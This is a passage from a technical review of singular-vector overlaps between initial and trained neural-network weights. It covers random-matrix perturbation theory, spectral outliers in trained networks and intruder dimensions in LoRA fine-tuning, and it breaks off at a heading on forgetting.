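A bound above 1 does not show that the vectors really move, so the actual effect of noise needs its own calculation. Take a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/1,000. Its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2, with a mean spacing of 0.002. Now add independent Gaussian noise with $\varepsilon$ times the Frobenius norm of $W_0$. Each of the numbers $u_i^\top E v_j$ has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, and averaging the square of the first-order formula over the noise gives, for two close singular values with gap $g$,

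$$\mathbb E\,O_{ij} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2 n g^2}.$$

For neighbours 0.002 apart, the first-order formula predicts an off-diagonal entry of 0.01 when the noise is 1% of the initial norm, 0.11 at 3% and 0.31 at 5%. With 1% noise, the diagonal entries are still about 0.96. At 5%, the predicted off-diagonal entries of a column add up to slightly more than 1, which is impossible, so the formula no longer holds and neighbours are thoroughly mixed. This happens even though the noise has a spectral norm of only 0.1, compared with 2 for the layer.

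The crossover comes at roughly $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$, or 3% for this layer and 1.6% for one of width 4,096. Wider layers have more singular values in the same band, so a smaller relative change mixes them. Low overlaps between individual bulk vectors are therefore weak evidence of anything beyond a little noise.

Allez and Bouchaud (2013), in *Eigenvector dynamics under free addition*, worked out what happens past the crossover for large symmetric matrices. They distinguish noise that is small compared with the spacing, noise that is larger than the spacing but still weak compared with the whole matrix, and noise comparable to the matrix. For an $N \times N$ Gaussian matrix with eigenvalues between −2 and 2 and weak noise, the new eigenvector in the middle of the spectrum has a mean squared overlap of

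$$\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{a^2+\varepsilon^4}$$

with the old eigenvector whose eigenvalue is $a$. As a function of $a$, this is a Cauchy curve, which has a rounded peak and long tails. In the tails it agrees with the first-order formula for symmetric matrices, $\varepsilon^2/(Na^2)$. Near the peak, the extra term $\varepsilon^4$ stops the overlap from growing without limit as the gap closes. They checked their full formula by simulation with $N=400$ and noise as strong as the original matrix, averaging over 1,000 noise samples, and the curves agreed closely. At that noise level, the peak for the middle eigenvector is only twice the chance value of $1/N$.

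### From eigenvectors to singular vectors

A simple construction carries much of this over to weight matrices. The symmetric matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & W \\ W^\top & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues $\pm s_i$, with eigenvectors that stack $u_i$ on top of $\pm v_i$ and divide by $\sqrt2$. (A rectangular $W$ adds some zero eigenvalues.) Applying eigenvector perturbation theory to this larger matrix gives the first-order formula for singular vectors, including the terms with the difference and the sum of $s_i$ and $s_j$.

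The results for Gaussian noise need more care, because noise in $W$ leaves two blocks of the larger matrix empty, while Allez and Bouchaud assume noise in every entry. For a square layer, the same calculation still works, since every row of the larger matrix receives the same total noise variance. In weak noise, the mean overlap between old vector $i$ and new vector $j$ is approximately

$$\mathbb E\,O_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{2n}\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{(s_i-s_j)^2+\gamma_j^2}, \qquad \gamma_j = \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{4-s_j^2},$$

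apart from a mirror term with $s_i + s_j$, which matters mainly for very small singular values. The formula describes a band around the diagonal. In a rectangular layer, the rows of the two blocks receive different amounts of noise, so the left and right bands differ.

For the 1,000 × 1,000 layer, the band around a singular value of 1 looks like this, with the exact dependence on $\varepsilon$ used for the stronger noise:

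| Noise as a share of the initial norm | Half-width of the band, in places | Mean overlap on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.067 |
| 20% | 19 | 0.017 |
| 50% | about 110 | 0.0034 |
| 100% | about 340 | 0.0014 |

The chance value is 0.001. With noise as large as the initial weights, the band still exists, but single entries vary by far more than the difference between 0.0014 and 0.001, so the band is visible only after averaging over many entries.

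Groups of vectors are preserved much better than single ones, because mixing within a group does not change the subspace it spans. At 10% noise, a block of 100 consecutive old vectors around a singular value of 1 has a subspace overlap of about 0.88 with the new vectors in the same 100 positions, though the diagonal entries average only 0.067. Allez and Bouchaud (2012) compare the old group with a larger new one, to allow for vectors that moved across the group's boundary. Adding 20 positions on either side of the new group raises the overlap in this example to about 0.95.

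### Two noisy copies of the same matrix

Two training runs may start from the same $W_0$ and each add its own noise, so neither matrix being compared is the clean original. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) solve this problem in *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* for large symmetric matrices of the form $C + \text{noise}$, where both copies share $C$ and the noises are independent. If the signs of the overlaps with $C$ behave as independent random numbers, the mean overlap matrix between the two copies is the product of the one between the first copy and $C$ and the one between $C$ and the second copy. The two Cauchy bands then combine into a wider one, which is twice as wide as either when the noises are equal and weak.

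The final formula requires the noise level and the two measured spectra, but not $C$ itself. It also covers correlated noise, because the shared part can be counted as part of $C$. If the two noises have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, only a fraction $1-\rho$ of that variance makes the copies differ. A correlation of 0.75 would therefore make a weak-noise band four times narrower than independent noise would. In a simulation with $N=500$ and a correlation of 0.54, the prediction closely matched the average overlaps. If $C$ is close to the identity, all the overlaps approach $1/N$, because a matrix with nearly equal eigenvalues has almost no preferred directions for the copies to share.

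To measure a band this faint, Bun and colleagues average each overlap over nearby eigenvalues, within a window of about $1/\sqrt N$. For $N = 1{,}000$ the window is about 0.03, which includes many eigenvalues but is still narrow compared with the whole spectrum. They used this method to compare correlations between 300 US stocks in 2004–2008 with those in 2008–2013. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues did not match the prediction for a fixed $C$ plus sampling noise, and Bun and colleagues suspect that the main market directions really changed.

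This second application also concerns singular vectors, because the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix $XX^\top$ are the left singular vectors of the data matrix $X$. Riabov, Tikhonov and Bouchaud (2025), in *Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods*, extended the result to two samples that share part of their data, and simulations with $N=300$ agreed with the extended result. But sampling noise in a covariance matrix is a different model from noise added to weights, so those formulas don't apply directly to a pair of trained layers. One can still use the same approach, which is to work out the band that noise alone would produce and look for vectors that moved more than that.

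### Adding a new direction

A spike $E = t\,uv^\top$, with unit vectors $u$ and $v$, puts the whole change into one direction, whereas noise spreads it over every direction. In the 1,000 × 1,000 layer, a spike of strength $t=2$ has only 6% of the Frobenius norm of $W_0$, but its spectral norm is 2, as large as that of $W_0$. Noise with the same Frobenius norm as the spike would have a spectral norm of 0.13 and would blur the overlap matrix by about two places. The spike has a quite different effect on the overlap matrix.

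Xie and Alanwar give an exact equation for the singular values of $W_0 + t\,uv^\top$ in terms of the overlaps of $u$ and $v$ with the old singular vectors. If $u$ and $v$ are random and independent of $W_0$, the squared overlaps are all about $1/n$ and the cross terms cancel. For a square matrix, a new singular value $z$ above the bulk must then satisfy

$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2-s_i^2} = \frac1t.$$

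In a large matrix whose bulk of singular values ends at 2, the left side is 1 at $z=2$ and falls towards 0 as $z$ grows. When $t$ is below 1, the right side is greater than 1, so the equation has no solution and no singular value separates from the bulk. When $t$ is above 1, the equation has exactly one solution, $z = t + 1/t$.

*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves this threshold for a broad class of random matrices and also derives how well the new singular vectors match the spike. In the square Gaussian case, the squared overlaps of the new top left vector with $u$ and the new top right vector with $v$ are both $1 - 1/t^2$ above the threshold and 0 below it.

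- With $t = 0.8$, the largest singular value stays at 2 and the top vector contains almost nothing of the spike, although the spectral norm of the update is 40% of that of $W_0$.
- With $t = 1.2$, the outlier is at 2.03, barely outside the bulk, and its squared overlap with the spike is 0.31.
- With $t = 2$, the outlier is at 2.5 and the overlap is 0.75.

So even a clear spectral outlier gives a noisy estimate of the direction that training added. In the earlier example, the non-zero mean common to the two random matrices acts as a shared spike of strength 3.2. For a shared spike of strength $t$, the overlap between the two top vectors is about $(1-1/t^2)^2$, which drops to 0.56 at $t=2$ and 0.09 at $t=1.2$. Pacco and Ros (2023), in *Overlaps between eigenvectors of spiked, correlated random matrices*, study the symmetric version of this problem when the random parts are also correlated,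 including the overlaps between one matrix's outlier vector and the other's bulk vectors.

For a rectangular layer, let $c$ be the smaller dimension divided by the larger one, and let the entries have a variance of 1 over the larger dimension. The bulk then ends at $1+\sqrt c$, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi find that the spike escapes when $t > c^{1/4}$. The outlier is at

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1+t^2)(c+t^2)}}{t},$$

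and the squared overlaps with the spike are

$$1-\frac{c(1+t^2)}{t^2(t^2+c)} \quad\text{(smaller side)}, \qquad 1-\frac{c+t^2}{t^2(t^2+1)} \quad\text{(larger side)}.$$

For a layer with 2,048 outputs and 512 inputs, $c = 1/4$, the threshold is 0.71, and the bulk ends at 1.5. A spike of strength 1 produces an outlier at 1.58, with an overlap of 0.60 on the input side and 0.375 on the output side. The spike is easier to recover from the right singular vectors because the input space has fewer dimensions for the noise to occupy.

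The threshold also depends on the initialisation. A random square orthogonal matrix has every singular value equal to 1, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that any spike, however weak, then produces an outlier singular value. At $t=0.1$ the outlier is at 1.05, and their general formula gives an overlap of 0.52 with the spike. These formulas all assume that the spike is independent of $W_0$, which may not be true of spikes that arise in training.

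### The blank column and the shifted diagonal

Against $W_0$, a strong independent spike produces a characteristic pattern in the top-left corner of either overlap matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose training adds one direction that resembles none of the old vectors and has the largest singular value. The new direction takes the first column of the overlap matrix, and each old vector moves down one place. Every diagonal entry is therefore 0, although training added only one direction. The subspace overlap of the top $k$ vectors is $(k-1)/k$, so it is 0 for $k=1$ and 0.9 for $k=10$. Maximum cosine shows the change most clearly here because it is low for the new vector and near 1 for the next few.

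The real table only approximates this picture. The first column still has to sum to 1, and its entries are not equally small. If the outlier is at $z$, the new top vector's mean overlap with an old vector of singular value $s$ is

$$\frac{t^2-1}{n}\,\frac{z^2+s^2}{(z^2-s^2)^2}.$$

At $t=2$ and $n=1{,}000$, this rises from 0.0005 for the smallest singular values to 0.006 for the largest. The largest entry in the column will be about 0.02, compared with 0.011 for a random vector, so the column is nearly blank. At $t=1.2$ the column is far from blank, because the outlier lies so close to the edge of the bulk that the old directions with the ten largest singular values together make up roughly 40% of the new top vector. A singular value can therefore leave the bulk well before its vector stops resembling the old ones, and a search for blank columns will miss spikes that are just above the threshold.

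The shift of the diagonal also fades further down. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi use a standard inequality for rank-one changes, $s_{i+1} \le s'_i \le s_{i-1}$, which means that no singular value can move past more than one of its old neighbours. One of the 1,000 singular values has left the bulk, so the other 999 spread out to fill the same range. The new second value sits almost where the old first one was, while the last value stays close to its old position. At $t=2$, the average shift is about 0.9 of a place at the top, a quarter of a place around a singular value of 1, and zero at the bottom. Where the shift is a fraction of a place, each new vector mixes the old ones on either side of it, so the spike blurs the middle of the overlap matrix even without noise.

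An update along an existing pair of singular vectors, $E = t\,u_kv_k^\top$ with $t>0$, moves no singular vector and only raises $s_k$ to $s_k + t$. The terms $u_i^\top E v_j$ in the first-order formula are zero for every $i \neq j$, and here the result is exact. If $u_k$ and $v_k$ were already the top pair, both overlap matrices remain the identity however large $t$ is. There is also no threshold to cross, because all of $t$ adds to the old singular value.

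If the update amplifies a lower-ranked singular pair, the order of the pairs can change. In the 1,000 × 1,000 layer, about 390 singular values are larger than 1. A rank-one update of strength 2 along a pair with singular value 1 raises that value to 3, which moves the pair to first place and the roughly 390 pairs above it down by one. More than a third of the overlap matrix's diagonal entries are then 0.

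| Spike of strength 2 | Top singular value afterwards | Largest overlap in the first column | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of $W_0$ | 2.5 | about 0.02 | shifted by one place near the top |
| Along the old top pair | 4 | 1 | unchanged |
| Along an old pair with singular value 1 | 3 | 1 | shifted by one place down to that pair's old position |

The diagonal shifts the same way in the first and third cases, so only the first column distinguishes a new direction from an old one that training strengthened.

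## What do the singular vectors of networks trained from random weights show?

Studies of networks trained from random weights provide only indirect evidence about the overlap matrix between initial and trained weights. Researchers have measured related properties of the singular vectors: whether the entries of individual vectors look random, how closely the vectors match a layer's activations, and how early in training they reach their final directions.

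### A trained layer that still looks mostly random

Thamm and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier until it classified every training image correctly, and it classified about 55% of new images correctly. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the entries of each right singular vector of the second hidden layer were random. Most vectors passed, and only those with the largest singular values failed. The gaps between neighbouring singular values also followed the statistics of a random matrix, in this network and in the fully connected layers of three much larger image classifiers.

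A vector that passes this test looks random, but it may be a different random vector from the one before training. At width 512, noise with 4.4% of the initial norm is enough to mix neighbouring bulk vectors thoroughly, and the mixtures would pass the test as easily as the originals. The result is therefore equally consistent with an overlap matrix that has a sharp diagonal in the bulk and one that has a broad band there.

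Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also affects how much of $W_0$ can remain in the trained weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the contribution of $W_0$ falls to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps and to almost nothing after 100,000. Thamm and colleagues trained this network without weight decay, so its bulk plausibly still comes from $W_0$. In a network trained with strong weight decay, a random-looking bulk could consist mostly of gradient noise.

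Thamm and colleagues also point out that the test cannot detect anything a network learns by imitating another network whose weights are random, because even a perfect imitation has random-looking weights. They expect the test to work for image classification because a low-rank term in the weights can hold the rule that the network learns.

### Rich, typical and lazy runs

To vary how far the weights moved, Thamm and colleagues multiplied the network's outputs by the factor $\alpha$ of Chizat and colleagues before converting them to probabilities. They also divided the loss by $\alpha^2$.

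| Run | $\alpha$ | Test accuracy | Singular values, second hidden layer | Vectors that look non-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | more large values than in the typical run | those with the largest and the smallest values |
| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | some large values above the bulk | those with the largest values |
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | almost unchanged | none |

The rich run's spectrum departed furthest from randomness, but the typical run had the best test accuracy. Three ordinary runs with different seeds scored between 54.7% and 55.2%, so the 2.5-point gap between the typical and rich runs is larger than the variation between those seeds.

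The lazy run is more puzzling because its second hidden layer looked entirely random, yet the network classified half the test images correctly, compared with a tenth for guessing. One reason is that this layer mattered little, since the network kept 42.3% accuracy with the layer's initial weights restored. The other is that $\Delta W$ was small compared with $W_0$, so the randomness of $W_0$ hid it. As the last section showed, an independent spike in a square layer produces no outlier until its strength reaches half the largest singular value of $W_0$.

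Thamm and colleagues therefore subtracted $W_0$ and repeated the analysis on $\Delta W$ for all three hidden layers. The singular values of $\Delta W$ did not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the vectors with the largest singular values failed the randomness test. Most of the other vectors passed, and the gaps between singular values again looked random. They conclude that the lazy update has a random bulk plus a low-rank part that holds the learned information.

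The low-rank part is well supported, but the evidence linking it to useful information is weaker. The positive mean of ReLU activations can make the top right-singular vector of an update fail the test regardless of the labels. Running the same analysis on a lazy network trained with random labels would show how much of the effect comes from the activations alone.

An overlap matrix between $W_0$ and $W$ would detect much smaller updates than the randomness test does. But pure noise would change it in the same way, so the update $\Delta W$ is the better matrix to examine for a lazy layer.

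### Learned spikes depend on the initial weights

The spike formulas of the last section assume that the added direction is independent of $W_0$. Training breaks this assumption from the first step. In the update from one example, $-\eta\,g h^\top$, the gradient $g$ depends on the layer's output $W_0h$, because that output affects both the network's error and how the error passes back through the nonlinearity. After the first step, $h$ also depends on $W_0$, because the gradients that updated the earlier layers passed back through $W_0^\top$.

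A simple case shows how much this can matter. Take a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian layer with entries of variance 1/1,000 and a random input direction $v$, and suppose that training adds a spike whose left vector is the layer's own response to $v$. That response, $W_0v$, has a length of about 1, so

$$W = W_0 + t\,(W_0v)\,v^\top = W_0\,(I + t\,vv^\top).$$

Training has in effect stretched the inputs along $v$ by a factor of $1+t$ before the old weights act on them. The product has the form of a data matrix with variance $(1+t)^2$ in one direction and 1 in all others, so the standard results for covariance matrices apply. A singular value leaves the bulk when $(1+t)^2 > 2$, or $t > 0.41$, whereas the threshold for an independent spike is $t > 1$.

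| Spike strength $t$ | Outlier, independent spike | Outlier, spike along $W_0v$ | Overlap of top right vector with $v$, independent | The same, spike along $W_0v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 2.17 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 2.47 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

If training instead opposes the layer's response (negative $t$), the spike produces an outlier only when its strength exceeds 2.41. The independent formula can therefore err in either direction. The dependence also increases the overlap between the new top left vector and the strongest old direction. With the outlier at 2.47, this entry in the new column of the overlap matrix has a mean of about 0.012, roughly twice what an independent spike would give if it produced the same outlier.

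Lauditi and colleagues solve the general problem for very wide networks. Their equations describe how strongly the spike vectors correlate with each other and how each spike vector responds to earlier signals that passed through $W_0$. If the responses are zero, a single spike in a square layer again produces an outlier at $t + 1/t$, as in the independent case. With the responses included, the outliers are the values at which the determinant of a matrix with four rows per spike is zero. The computation grows with the cube of the number of spikes, which soon becomes very large because every training example in every step adds one.

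They checked the theory on networks with three hidden layers, trained on a target that depends on one direction of a 10-dimensional input. The theory correctly predicted how the outliers grew during training. The exact calculation usually takes too much computation for realistic image networks, so for those they checked only whether the measured spectra had the predicted form.

Lauditi and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with widths from 256 to 2,048 channels. In the layer they plot, the bulk of the singular values stayed in place while a few moved out of it over thousands of steps, in much the same way at every width. In a network of width 256 trained on ImageNet, the bulk itself moved towards smaller values and a tail grew beyond its upper edge. Language models between 192 and 1,536 units wide, trained on 4 billion tokens of web text, departed even more clearly from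 the pattern of a fixed bulk with a few outliers.

They attribute the difference to the number of outputs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but a language model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far more than the width of its layers. Each output contributes its own direction to the gradient, so a single update can have a rank comparable to the width. In a linear toy network with about as many outputs as hidden units, one gradient step deformed the bulk. This result supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because the toy model covers only one step and the real tasks also differ in their data. Still, it is unsafe to assume that a large language model's overlap matrix will show an intact band and a few new columns.

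### Matching singular vectors to activations

Researchers can also check what the singular vectors of language models line up with. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, query, key and value matrices control what each token takes from the others, an attention-output matrix combines the results, and an up-projection and a down-projection then process each token separately. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) studied these matrices in three pretrained models, BERT, Pythia and Llama.

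They ran text through each model, collected the activations $x$ that enter a layer, subtracted the mean and computed the covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors $f_j$ are the principal directions in which the activations vary. For each right singular vector $v_k$ of the layer's weights, they then took the best match:

$$O_k = \max_j\,(v_k\cdot f_j).$$

This is a maximum cosine, and $W_0$ plays no part in it.

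In an up-projection matrix of BERT, $O_k$ exceeded 0.5 for vectors whose singular values lay above or below the bulk. The best of 768 random matches in the layer's 768 input dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.12. Inside the bulk the overlap dropped considerably, though Staats and colleagues plot these values without giving numbers. The outlying vectors of a Llama query matrix also matched activation directions. An attention-output matrix of Pythia had no outliers and almost no overlap.

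These matches are far too strong to be chance, but they can arise without useful learning. The weights can pick up the directions in which the inputs vary most even when the error signal has no stable direction, as in the age-estimation networks of Park and colleagues. Staats and colleagues subtract the mean activation, which removes only the simplest shared direction. The maximum over $j$ also does not show which eigenvector matched, so a high value could come from a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

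Pythia's developers released checkpoints from its whole pretraining run of 143,000 updates, so Staats and colleagues could track the overlap between singular vectors and activation directions in one block. There was no overlap at the start. After 1,000 updates, the vectors with the largest singular values had begun to match activation directions in every type of matrix. The match later grew in the query, key and value matrices and faded in the attention-output matrix. In the down-projection, the vectors with the smallest singular values matched activation directions only late in training.

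Staats and colleagues describe attention-output matrices as close to their random initial state because their singular values stay within the Marchenko–Pastur range. But the matrix they followed had changed enough after 1,000 updates to match the activations, and it later lost that match. A spectrum that looks like a random matrix's at the end of training therefore does not show that the singular vectors are still those of $W_0$. Comparing the singular vectors at the first and last checkpoints would show whether they are for Pythia.

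### Small singular values

The matches below the bulk are surprising because input along a direction with a small singular value barely affects the layer's output. Staats and colleagues explain the matches by the shape of the matrices. A random square matrix already has many singular values near zero, so another small one hardly stands out. In a random rectangular matrix, all the singular values start well above zero, so training can make a direction stand out by shrinking its singular value.

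To test whether these directions matter, they sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in all matrices of one type. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity greatly. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle of the spectrum.

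In a second test, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation across five seeds, but it fell sharply when they removed them afterwards. They infer that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning.

A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that the network can repair the damage only when fine-tuning comes after the removal. The Pythia experiment also shows that small singular values can matter in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. Repeating the BERT test with a short period of further training after each removal would distinguish between the two explanations.

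### When do the leading directions settle?

Among these studies, David Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, comes closest to computing an overlap matrix between $W_0$ and $W$. Yunis and his co-authors compared the singular vectors of each checkpoint with those of the final weights for an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. In all four, the leading singular vectors reached their final directions earlier than those with smaller singular values.

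Yunis links this to the singular values. The largest ones grew fastest, and the wide gaps around them limit how far their vectors can turn. In the bulk, the singular values are so close together that even slight noise keeps mixing neighbouring vectors until the last steps of training. The late settling of the lower vectors is therefore not evidence that the network learns something in those directions late. In the image classifier, the agreement changed abruptly when the learning rate fell by a factor of ten, which would also have reduced the noise.

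For a checkpoint taken before the first update, the same formula compares $W_0$ with the trained weights. But Yunis plots only the diagonal of the overlap matrix, and a diagonal entry can be low either because training replaced a singular vector or because a new outlier moved it down one place in the ordering.

The thesis also compares networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones, which they can only memorise. A fully connected network reached zero training error on both, but the effective rank of its middle layers was much lower with true labels. Yunis also measured the alignment between neighbouring layers, using the cosines between the left singular vectors of one layer and the right singular vectors of the next. A high cosine means that an output direction of the first layer closely matches an input direction of the next. With true labels this alignment lasted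 throughout training in the middle layers, but with random labels it appeared and then faded.

The convolutional classifier and the speech recogniser showed the same pattern, though the alignment was weaker and the speech recogniser never fitted the random labels completely. Yunis suggests that examples of a real class share structure that the weights can reuse, while random labels force the network to store examples separately. He kept the learning rate constant to avoid one confounding factor, but the amount of training needed to fit the data remains another, because the networks fitted the random labels only late in training.

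This is better evidence than a rank measurement alone, because true and random labels gave different spectra for networks with the same training error. It may not apply to fine-tuning, since swapping the labels in Altaf's preference experiment barely changed the stable rank of the update.

### Do outliers hold useful structure?

If spectral outliers contain what a network learned, removing them should hurt performance more than removing bulk components. Yunis set half the singular values to zero in every matrix except the last layer's. Networks that kept the top half performed almost as well as before. The large components therefore matter, but they would in almost any matrix, because they have the largest effect on the output.

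Staats and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with every layer trained and one with the first two hidden layers frozen at their random initial weights. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the other reached 46%. After they removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers, the fully trained network still had 50% accuracy, while the one with frozen layers fell to chance level.

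The frozen layers kept their random weights, but the layers above them learned to use their outputs. A removal experiment therefore measures how much the rest of the network depends on the removed part. Accuracy can drop sharply even if training never changed that part, so a large drop is not evidence that it contained anything learned.

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) ran removals of this kind on the attention matrices of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on sentence completion (HellaSwag), exam questions (MMLU) and physical common sense (PIQA). Guessing scores about 25% on the first two tests and about 50% on PIQA.

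| Model | Singular values set to zero | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | all 112,458 outliers | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% | 82.3% → 50.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 from the bulk | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 from the bulk, value matrices only | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% | 81.2% → 77.9% |

Dewage and colleagues conclude that the outliers hold the dominant learned structure and that the bulk holds some as well. Their comparison is limited because the outlier removal and the broad bulk removal used different models, and each bulk removal used a single random selection. The bulk removals also matched the outliers in number but not in size. In Mistral, the outliers made up between 44% and 88% of the sum of squared singular values, depending on the type of matrix, so removing them deleted a large share of each matrix.

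The definition of an outlier is also a problem. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level from the median squared singular value, which they acknowledge is approximate. With the usual formula for the edge of the bulk, the threshold on the squared singular values of a square matrix is then twice that median. In a Gaussian matrix whose bulk runs from 0 to 2, this puts the cut at 1.14, and about 31% of the singular values count as outliers although all of them are noise. Noise matrices with the shapes of Mistral's attention matrices would have about 91,000 such outliers, compared with 112,458 in the real model. Most of the real model's outliers are therefore better described as the upper part of the spectrum.

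The LLaMA-3 result is harder to dismiss because removing about a fifth of the value matrices' singular values, all from below the threshold, reduced the exam score to chance level. The model therefore depends on these components, but determining whether they come from training or from the initial weights would require a comparison with $W_0$.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, connect a special kind of outlier with overfitting. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and becomes accurate on new data only much later. They trained one network, with hidden layers of 200 units, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps, then fell as training continued towards ten million steps, while training accuracy stayed near 100%.

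At each checkpoint they randomly shuffled the entries of every weight matrix and looked for singular values well above the bulk of the shuffled matrix, which they call correlation traps. There were practically none while the network was memorising or improving on new data. Traps appeared when test accuracy began to fall, and multiplied as it fell further. The same pattern occurred in a small transformer that learned modular addition and in a larger one that learned to combine facts. In the digit network, weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy.

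Shuffling destroys any structure that depends on the arrangement of rows and columns, so a trap cannot be an ordinary learned spike. It can come from a non-zero mean or a few enormous weights, which survive shuffling. In a 200 × 200 layer, a mean of about 7% of the standard deviation is enough to produce a trap, and so is a single weight about 14 standard deviations from zero. Extreme weights can also produce an outlier in the original trained spectrum, because a matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as its largest entry in absolute value. Shuffling takes little compute and can check for this before the outlier's singular vectors are interpreted.

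Traps are only a warning sign, since Prakash and Martin found that some are harmless. To tell which ones matter, they feed random inputs through the network and measure how much each trap affects its outputs.

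## What do overlaps show when training starts from a pretrained model?

When a network trains from random weights, a singular vector of $W_0$ that survives training is left over from the random initialization. In fine-tuning, $W_0$ comes from a trained model, so a surviving singular vector may carry something the model learned in pretraining. A layer can therefore overlap almost perfectly with $W_0$ and still contain many learned features, all from pretraining. A low overlap can mean that fine-tuning added new features, damaged old ones, or both.

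Most studies of overlaps in fine-tuning also examine forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning, and whether new or rotated singular vectors cause it. Comparing overlaps with test scores can only show a correlation, so some studies also change the singular values or vectors directly and test the model again.

### How LoRA limits the update

With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer's weights become

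$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. The two trainable matrices $A$ and $B$ together form an adapter. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer and rank 16, they hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. $A$ starts with random Gaussian entries and $B$ with zeros, so the model is unchanged at the start.

Shuttleworth and colleagues work out how the first step differs from full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, one step of gradient descent in full fine-tuning changes them by $-\eta G$. In LoRA, $A$ receives no gradient at the first step because $B$ is zero, and the layer changes by

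$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A_0^\top A_0 .$$

The factor $A_0^\top A_0$ confines the right singular vectors of this first update to the span of the $r$ random rows of $A_0$. Later steps also change $A$, but the update never has more than $r$ non-zero singular values. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, and its updates to RoBERTa-base, a small language model used for classification, had an effective rank above 400.

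### Finding intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues plotted the cosines between the singular vectors of $W_0$ and those of the fine-tuned weights. For the language model LLaMA2-7B, full fine-tuning gave an almost perfect diagonal. LoRA gave a shifted diagonal with nearly blank columns, as an independent spike does. The nearly blank columns correspond to intruder dimensions, which are new singular vectors whose largest cosine with any old one is below a threshold $\epsilon$. They usually counted the intruder dimensions among the top ten left singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix and summed the counts over the whole model.

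They fine-tuned RoBERTa on six classification tasks, including sentiment analysis, fact checking and common-sense questions, with ranks from 1 to 64. They also examined LLaMA models that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions, write code or solve mathematics problems.

LoRA produced intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the top ten vectors, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, which are easier to fall below. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had no intruders and closely resembled full fine-tuning.

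The number of intruders also depends on settings other than rank. These results used $\alpha = 2r$, which keeps the factor $\alpha/r$ at 2. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, RoBERTa had intruders at every rank. Higher learning rates produced more intruders. Freezing $A$ with all its singular values set to 1 produced far fewer. Changing the random seed made almost no difference.

A vector can fall below the threshold without being new. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's highest cosine with any old vector is about 0.06, so at $\epsilon = 0.5$ many vectors count as intruders although they clearly overlap with old ones. For example, an equal mix of five old vectors has a cosine of 0.45 with each, so it counts as an intruder even though it lies entirely in the space those five span.

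Mixing of this kind is unlikely among leading singular vectors whose singular values are far apart, but common in the bulk. When Shuttleworth and colleagues extended the search to whole matrices, the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA shrank. On some tasks, full fine-tuning had more intruders than rank-1 LoRA once the search reached the weakest fifth of the singular vectors. In LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on code, the two methods had very similar numbers of intruders throughout. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute the similarity to the large difference between code and ordinary text, but mixing in the bulk could also explain part of it. Measuring each new vector's overlap with a whole group of neighbouring old vectors would distinguish the two explanations.

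### Do intruders cause forgetting?

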